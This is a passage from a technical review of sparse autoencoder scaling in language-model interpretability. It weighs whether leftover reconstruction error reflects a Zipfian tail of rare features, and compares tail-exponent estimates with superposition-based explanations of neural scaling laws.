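By this estimate, the features that a million-latent dictionary has not learned account for only about 3% of the activation variance. They make up 15% of its error, compared with 40% for the smaller dictionary. But the estimate depends on the fitted floor, which would include any features so rare that their contribution to the error hardly falls over this range of dictionary sizes.

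At four other layers, two in each Gemma model, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew instead of staying constant, although few autoencoders were available there to check the trend.

### Is the nonlinear error something other than features?

Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear error consists mostly of mistakes the autoencoder makes on features it has already learned. They ran several tests to see whether the nonlinear error differs from the linear part.

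In one experiment, they trained new autoencoders separately on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error from the 16,000-latent dictionary. The autoencoder trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part. Latents trained on the linear part also scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated measure of interpretability. These differences are in the expected direction but small. The autoencoder still explained 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error, and without a similar test on matched noise, we don't know how much of that reflects real features.

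They also tried to shrink the nonlinear error in two ways. The first kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that searches for a better combination of latents for each token. This cut the total error by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. If the nonlinear error came mainly from the encoder producing poor combinations, we would expect it to fall more, although gradient pursuit doesn't always find the best combination either.

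The second attempt used autoencoders trained on the outputs of earlier parts of the network, which add up to the activation at layer 20. Their reconstructions predicted 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error. So at least some of that error is information these autoencoders had already captured, but most of it remains unexplained.

If the nonlinear error came from a Zipfian tail of missing features with α = 0.16, going from 16,000 to 1 million latents should roughly halve it. For the error to stay within 10% of its starting value over that range, α would have to be below about 0.025. The constant part of the error is therefore evidence against a tail of the kind that the GPT-4 exponent suggests, at least as an explanation for that part.

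However, the test can misclassify missing features. The matrix B can only isolate them if they lie in directions that the learned features rarely use. Suppose instead that both groups are spread evenly over all directions, and that missing features have a share f of the variance. The best B then simply multiplies the activation by f, and the nonlinear error is

f × (1 − f)

With f = 0.1, this is 0.09, so 90% of the error from missing features would be labelled nonlinear even though every feature is linear.

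This probably explains why one test of the method failed. Engels and colleagues generated artificial activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with a power law built in, and simulated smaller dictionaries by leaving directions out. They added no noise, so the nonlinear error should have been zero. Instead, it rose and then fell in a parabola as they removed more directions, like f × (1 − f). The method worked much better on artificial activations built from latents that an autoencoder had learned. There, the estimated nonlinear error correlated at 0.90 with the amount of noise they added to the reconstruction.

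It is an open question which version is more realistic for very rare features, because the latents an autoencoder has learned are the ones common enough to find. But the formula also predicts how the nonlinear error should change as latents are added. If the whole error at layer 20 came from missing features in random directions, its nonlinear part would fall from 0.21 at 16,000 latents to 0.17 at 1 million. The measured nonlinear error starts lower and stays roughly flat. Missing features could account for some of it, but this simple model doesn't fit all of it.

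### Making rare features common

A more direct test is to change how often the features occur. A medical feature that appears once in 10 million tokens of general text might appear once in 100,000 tokens of clinical text. In 50 million training tokens, it would then occur about 500 times instead of 5. If rare features cause much of the remaining error, training the autoencoder on specialised text should reduce that error without a larger dictionary.

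*Decoding Dark Matter* took a general dictionary with 16,384 latents and trained it further on 13.9 million tokens of web text that resembled physics papers. The researchers then listed the ten tokens that each latent most strongly promotes in the model's output. These lists included many more of the rare tokens in physics papers than the lists from a dictionary trained further on general web text. Both dictionaries were trained on the same subject model, so that model must already have represented something about these rare tokens that the general dictionary missed.

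O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) measured the leftover error in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. They trained autoencoders on layer 20 activations from the two Gemma 2 models, using only medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens in total. These autoencoders explained about 15 to 20% more variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope ones, and their latents were more specialised. One latent was for infectious mononucleosis and another for taste sensations, while some of the Gemma Scope latents active on the same kind of text responded to words such as "often" and "get".

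They then applied the method of Engels and colleagues to the 9B model. The remaining error was smaller and less linearly predictable than Gemma Scope's. We would expect this if general dictionaries miss many medical features and specialised training recovers them. This result is probably the best evidence that rare features account for some of the linearly predictable error.

It doesn't show how much, because specialised text differs in other ways:

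- More than 90% of the examples came from one collection of medical entrance-exam questions, and all the examples followed a uniform format. An autoencoder trained on them can learn this format, which Gemma Scope had no particular reason to do. Part of the improvement may come from very common formatting features.
- Narrow text presumably uses fewer features overall, so a dictionary of the same size covers more of them even if frequencies within the domain aren't Zipfian.
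- For the 9B model, the target number of active latents rose from 20 for the smallest dictionary to about 650 for the largest. The results therefore can't show how the error changes with dictionary size at fixed sparsity.

O'Neill and colleagues report a higher nonlinear error for their autoencoders, but this result is also hard to interpret because they define the error as a share of the activation variance and describe it as if it were a share of the leftover error. Specialised training made the nonlinear error larger in absolute terms if the definition is right, but it may only have removed the linear part of the error if the description is right.

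A cleaner experiment would mix the same clinical text into general text in different proportions, while keeping the dictionary size, sparsity and amount of training fixed. It would measure the error on clinical text each time. If undiscovered rare features contribute to the error, it should fall gradually as the clinical share rises, and the new latents should represent features that were previously too rare to learn.

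### A slow tail that looks like a floor

The estimate that absent features carry 3% of the variance depends on separating their contribution from the error floor, which is difficult when feature frequencies fall off slowly. With α = 0.16 and an infinite list of equally strong features, 6.9% of all feature occurrences come from features beyond the 10 million most common, and 3.3% from features beyond the billion most common. A hundredfold larger dictionary would therefore lower the error by less than 4 percentage points.

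Such a tail can't account for all the remaining error at layer 20. At a million latents, the fitted total error falls with a local slope of only about 0.05, so part of the error must be falling more slowly than a tail with α = 0.16. A much slower tail, with α = 0.05, can't explain the error on its own either, unless the common features are stronger or more numerous than Zipf's law implies. It would put about 49% of feature occurrences beyond the first million features, which is more than twice the measured error.

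But part of the apparent floor could be a tail. We can replace the fitted curve with a sum of three terms: a lower floor of 0.150, a tail with α = 0.16 that contributes 0.068 at a million latents, and a small term that falls quickly and matters only for the smaller dictionaries. The last term might represent how coarsely a small dictionary covers common features. The two curves are as follows.

| Dictionary size | Fitted curve, floor of 0.186 | Slow tail, floor of 0.150 |
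|---|---|---|
| 2^14 (16,000) | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| 2^17 (131,000) | 0.251 | 0.251 |
| 2^20 (1 million) | 0.219 | 0.219 |
| 2^24 (17 million) | 0.200 | 0.194 |
| 2^27 (134 million) | 0.193 | 0.182 |
| 2^30 (1.1 billion) | 0.190 | 0.173 |

The curves differ by no more than about half a percent between 16,000 and 1 million latents. But at 1 million latents, undiscovered features carry about 7% of the activation variance in the second, twice as much as in the first.

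If researchers could measure the error to within 1%, dictionaries of up to 17 million latents, all trained to convergence, would be just enough to separate the two curves, which differ by 3% at that size. If the uncertainty were several percent, they would need dictionaries of around a billion latents, where the difference reaches 9%. Going from a million latents to a billion would take about 90 times as many training tokens at the rate measured for GPT-4, and the extra error from undertraining would again look like a floor.

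## Do the different estimates of the tail exponent agree?

An error curve alone can't determine the tail exponent α, because a slow tail and a floor look similar. Researchers can also estimate α from the latents' firing rates, their importance, and how language models improve with size. If one Zipfian tail produces all these measurements, they should give roughly the same value of α.

The language-model estimates come from two studies of how prediction loss falls as models grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found an exponent of about 0.07 for the number of parameters. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found 0.34. Michaud and colleagues suggest treating these exponents as α if features are the quanta of the quantization model, though they call the idea "highly speculative".

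We convert each kind of measurement to α differently. In the simple theory, α equals both the loss exponent of an error curve and the language-model exponent. A ranking of firing rates or importances has a slope of −(1 + α), so we drop the minus sign and subtract 1 to get α.

| Route | Source | Measured value | Implied α | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error curve with a floor, GPT-4, k = 8 to 128 | Gao and colleagues | 0.10 to 0.22 | 0.10 to 0.22 | Features are equally strong, and one latent captures each |
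| Error curve with a floor, three layers of Gemma 2 2B | Zaher and colleagues | 0.38 to 0.40 | 0.38 to 0.40 | Same |
| Error curve without a floor, same layers | Zaher and colleagues | 0.12 to 0.23 | 0.12 to 0.23 | Same, and all the remaining error comes from the tail |
| Error curve with a floor, Llama-3.1 8B | Koriagin and colleagues | 0.49 | 0.49 | Features are equally strong, and one latent captures each |
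| Firing rates, Gemma Scope | Michaud and colleagues | −0.57 to −0.74 | −0.43 to −0.26 | Each latent fires exactly when one feature is present |
| Firing rates, TopK on Gemma 2 2B | *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* | −1.00 to −1.20 | 0.00 to 0.20 | Same |
| Importance, same autoencoders | *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* | −1.03 to −1.27 | 0.03 to 0.27 | Latents are as important as the features they match |
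| Language-model loss | Kaplan and colleagues | 0.07 | 0.07 | Features are quanta, and their number grows in proportion to parameters |
| Language-model loss | Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.34 | Same |

The estimates don't agree, and the differences are large in practice even if we ignore the negative ones. With α = 0.07, a dictionary of the million most common features would miss about 37% of feature occurrences, and with α = 0.49 it would miss about 0.1%.

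The three Gemma layers offer a little support for a common tail. If the tail came mainly from how often concepts occur in text, we would expect similar exponents at every layer. The exponents fitted with a floor are almost identical, but there are only three layers, and the exponents fitted without a floor differ by a factor of two.

### Firing-rate slopes

Michaud and colleagues read their firing-rate slopes as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. This looks like a slip, because those figures are values of the rank exponent s. They define the frequency of feature i as proportional to i^(−(1+α)), so a slope of −0.74 means that 1 + α is 0.74 and α is −0.26.

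The correction matters because Michaud and colleagues were asking whether autoencoders use most of their latents on a few common manifolds. In their model, this happens when the tiling exponent β is below α. With α = 0.6, a manifold with β = 0.4 would be enough to cause the problem, but if α is negative, no positive β is low enough. Taken literally, the corrected slopes are therefore evidence against the problem, though Michaud and colleagues warn that absorption, combined features and tiling could distort the firing rates.

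An infinite list of features cannot have a negative α, so these values more likely reflect the range of ranks that Michaud and colleagues fitted.

The other study of Gemma 2 2B also reports a power law that we shouldn't convert. Peter and Søgaard calculated the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the latents' directions, which describe how evenly those directions spread through activation space. The eigenvalues follow a power law with slopes of −0.54 to −0.72 and an R² of about 0.92, a better fit than for either firing rates or importance. But the calculation weights every latent equally, however often it fires, so the slopes give no direct information about frequency.

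### Importance slopes

Importance is the best quantity to compare with an error curve, since in the ideal case the error is the total importance of the features the dictionary misses. Peter and Søgaard have some direct evidence for this. They ranked the latents of a trained autoencoder by importance and by firing rate, kept only the top of each ranking, and measured the reconstruction error. Ranking by importance gave the lower error at every size they tried.

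The implied α of 0.03 to 0.27 overlaps most of the error-curve values, but the range is so wide that this is weak evidence of agreement. Because α is the slope minus 1 and the slope is near 1, a small relative error in the slope becomes a large one in α. An error of about 10% in a slope of 1.15 covers the whole range. A dictionary of the million most common features would miss about 65% of occurrences if α were 0.03 and about 2% if it were 0.27.

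The trend within the range is also discouraging. The larger dictionaries had somewhat shallower slopes, and they also had more active latents, with k rising from 64 to 256. The GPT-4 law gives loss exponents of 0.19 at k = 64 and 0.25 at k = 256. So the α implied by importance falls as k rises, while the α implied by the error curve increases. (Dictionary size changed too, so this isn't a clean comparison.)

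Even a closer match would be weak evidence about the subject model's features, because the two measurements aren't independent. Gao and colleagues define a latent's importance as an approximation of its effect on the error. If a larger dictionary mostly keeps the latents of a smaller one and adds less important ones, the ranking of importances and the error curve must roughly agree. They would agree whether the added latents were rare features, pieces of common features or combinations of them.

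### Language-model exponents

The two language-model exponents differ fivefold because, as with autoencoders, the exponent depends heavily on whether the fit has a floor. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a pure power law, while Hoffmann and colleagues included a floor of 1.69 for the part of text that no model can predict. With unlimited training data, the total loss in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula falls with an average slope of about 0.08 between 100 million and 1 billion parameters, which is close to the 0.07 that Kaplan and colleagues found.

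Text is inherently unpredictable, so the constant is easier to justify here than in an autoencoder's error curve. That probably makes 0.34 the better figure. It is twice the GPT-4 exponent at k = 32 but fairly close to the exponents for Gemma and Llama. If we had only those two models and the fits with a floor, the estimates would seem to agree quite well.

### The exponent changes with sparsity

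The GPT-4 loss exponent rises with k, but a feature's frequency and strength can't depend on k. So we can't make the simple theory fit by letting rare features be weaker or stronger than common ones, although this would change the exponent at any single k.

A limit on active latents could explain the rise. Suppose a token has 32 equally strong features on average, the number varies as it would if features occurred independently, and α is 0.25. A dictionary with 2^16 latents then misses 5.4% of feature occurrences, and one with 2^20 misses 2.7%. The autoencoder also has to drop any features beyond the k it can use for each token.

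| k | Error at 2^16 latents | Error at 2^20 latents | Exponent between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 32 | 0.100 | 0.084 | 0.06 |
| 40 | 0.058 | 0.032 | 0.21 |
| 64 | 0.054 | 0.027 | 0.25 |

The frequencies are the same in every row. When k is small, a new latent hardly helps, because the autoencoder can only use it in place of another. The exponent reaches α only when k is well above the number of features active on a token.

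If this happens in GPT-4, its true α is at least 0.22, and the loss exponent should stop rising at some larger k. The fitted law has no such plateau, and one may be hard to find because the law breaks down as k approaches the number of dimensions.

The example fits the measurements only loosely. Its exponent changes abruptly, whereas GPT-4's rises steadily over a 16-fold range of k. Its floor at k = 16 is half of the variance, while the fitted floor for GPT-4 is only about 0.21. Features of unequal strength would help with both problems, because the autoencoder could keep the strongest ones and lose less variance.

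Tiling could also explain why the loss exponent rises with k. If the loss exponent is the smaller of α and β, and β rises with k because several latents together can approximate a curved surface better, then the loss exponent would rise until it reached α. Zaher and colleagues built artificial manifolds but used k = 32 throughout, so their results can't confirm this.

The value of k may also change what the latents represent, which would be less helpful to the Zipfian theory. An autoencoder that can use only a few latents per input is more likely to learn combinations of features. The error curve would then depend on how often those combinations occur, and we couldn't recover the frequencies of individual features from it without knowing which combinations the autoencoder had learned.

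### The exponent changes with the subject model

Within the GPT-4 series, Gao and colleagues found worse loss exponents for larger subject models at k = 32. This makes it harder to equate the autoencoder's exponent with the language model's. Under the quantization model, the whole family shares one list of quanta and therefore a single α, but the autoencoders' exponent differs between subject models.

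A finite list of features could reconcile the two. If a small model has learned only the most common features, a dictionary of a given size gets closer to the end of that model's list, and the error falls faster as the dictionary grows. With α = 0.16 and a million latents, the local exponent is 0.52 for a model with 10 million features, 0.31 for one with 100 million and 0.24 for one with a billion. The exponent falls as the model grows, even though α stays the same. However, a finite list also makes the error curve steepen as the dictionary grows, and a floor would again have to hide that steepening.

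The limit on active latents can also explain the lower exponents in larger models. In the example above with k = 40, raising the average number of features per token from 32 to 40 lowers the exponent from 0.21 to 0.07. Larger models could also have manifolds of higher dimension, which would lower β, or rare features that are relatively stronger. Researchers could test whether the limit is responsible by raising k along with model size. If the exponents became equal at some ratio of k to model size, crowding would be the likely cause, and there would be no need to assume that larger models have a heavier tail.

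Neither result refutes a Zipfian tail, because many possible adjustments could make each result consistent with one. But each adjustment adds a quantity that nobody has measured, such as the number of features per token, and the estimate of α depends on the value we choose for it.

### Can neural scaling work without a tail?

A Zipfian tail would explain why language models improve as a power law, which is part of its appeal. Liu and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require such a tail. They used weight decay, a training term that normally shrinks a network's weights, to control the amount of superposition in toy networks. Ordinary weight decay made the networks drop rare features. Reversing it pushed every feature's vector towards length 1, so the networks represented nearly all the features.

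The loss followed a power law under weak superposition only if the feature frequencies did. With strong superposition, it fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the network's width, even if the frequencies fell exponentially or linearly. This is because when one feature is active, the network also gets a small false reading for every other feature whose vector isn't perpendicular to the active feature's vector. The squared error is proportional to the squared overlap between the vectors, which averages about 1/m for many vectors packed into m dimensions, whatever the features' frequencies.

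The 1/m result doesn't hold if the frequencies are very unequal. Only about m²/2 vectors can keep their overlaps this small, and rarer features overlap more. If the rarer features dominate the loss, the loss falls as m^(−2α). In their experiments, Liu and colleagues found that the exponent was roughly the larger of 1 and 2α, but they couldn't derive where it switches from one to the other. The tail therefore affects the exponent only when α is above about 0.5, and all the estimates in the table are below that. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) also describes the 1/m result as holding when feature frequencies are sufficiently balanced.

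"Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling" places real language models in the strong superposition regime. It treats each vocabulary token as a feature, represented by the token's vector in the matrix that produces the model's predictions. Across four open model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), the squared overlaps between these vectors fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width, and loss fell as a power of width with exponent 0.91 ± 0.04. The paper infers an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 for the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

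This is decent evidence that interference matters, but tokens in the final matrix aren't the same as features in the middle of a network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* makes this point, arguing that the measurements don't identify what causes loss to scale throughout the network. Wider models are also usually deeper, so the measured exponent includes the effect of depth.

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) extend the theory to include network depth. They argue that one part of the loss is proportional to 1/width and another to 1/depth. The number of parameters is roughly proportional to width² × depth, so the best way to use more parameters is to increase width and depth in proportion. Each then grows as the cube root of the parameter count, and the loss falls with an exponent of 1/3. This is almost exactly the 0.34 in the table, and deriving it requires no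 assumption about a tail. They expect feature frequencies to affect mainly how high the loss is, not how steeply it falls.

The two theories also differ on how loss falls with the amount of training data. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, D tokens are enough to learn the quanta whose frequency exceeds some constant divided by D. Under Zipf's law there are about D^(1/(1+α)) of these, so the loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). With α = 0.34, the exponent should be 0.25. Liu and Gore again predict 1/3, based on how networks learn confident predictions. Hoffmann and colleagues originally reported 0.28, which is slightly closer to the Zipfian prediction, but a later reanalysis of their data gives 0.37, which is much closer to Liu and Gore's.

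Liu and Gore present their theory as a hypothesis that needs more verification. In their main fits, they fixed the exponents in advance and adjusted only the coefficients, so a good fit shows that the predicted exponents are compatible with the data but doesn't rule out others. They say that fits with free exponents also work well.

Other work supports the same conclusion, mostly in simplified networks. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) found that the whole curve of loss against width shifts downwards as feature frequencies become less equal, because the network adapts its representation to them. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) studies loss over training time rather than width. Without superposition, the exponent depends on the statistics of the data, but superposition breaks this link.

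None of this counts against Zipfian features. Token frequencies in the models that Liu and colleagues studied have a rank exponent close to 1, and the loss still scales as their theory predicts. Their theory also doesn't cover how an autoencoder's error falls with dictionary size. But the language-model exponents may be unrelated to α, in which case their overlap with the autoencoder exponents is a coincidence. Training language models of several sizes on artificial text with different frequency distributions could test this. If the tail controls scaling, the exponent should change with the distribution. If interference controls it, only the height of the curve should change, at least until α exceeds about 0.5.
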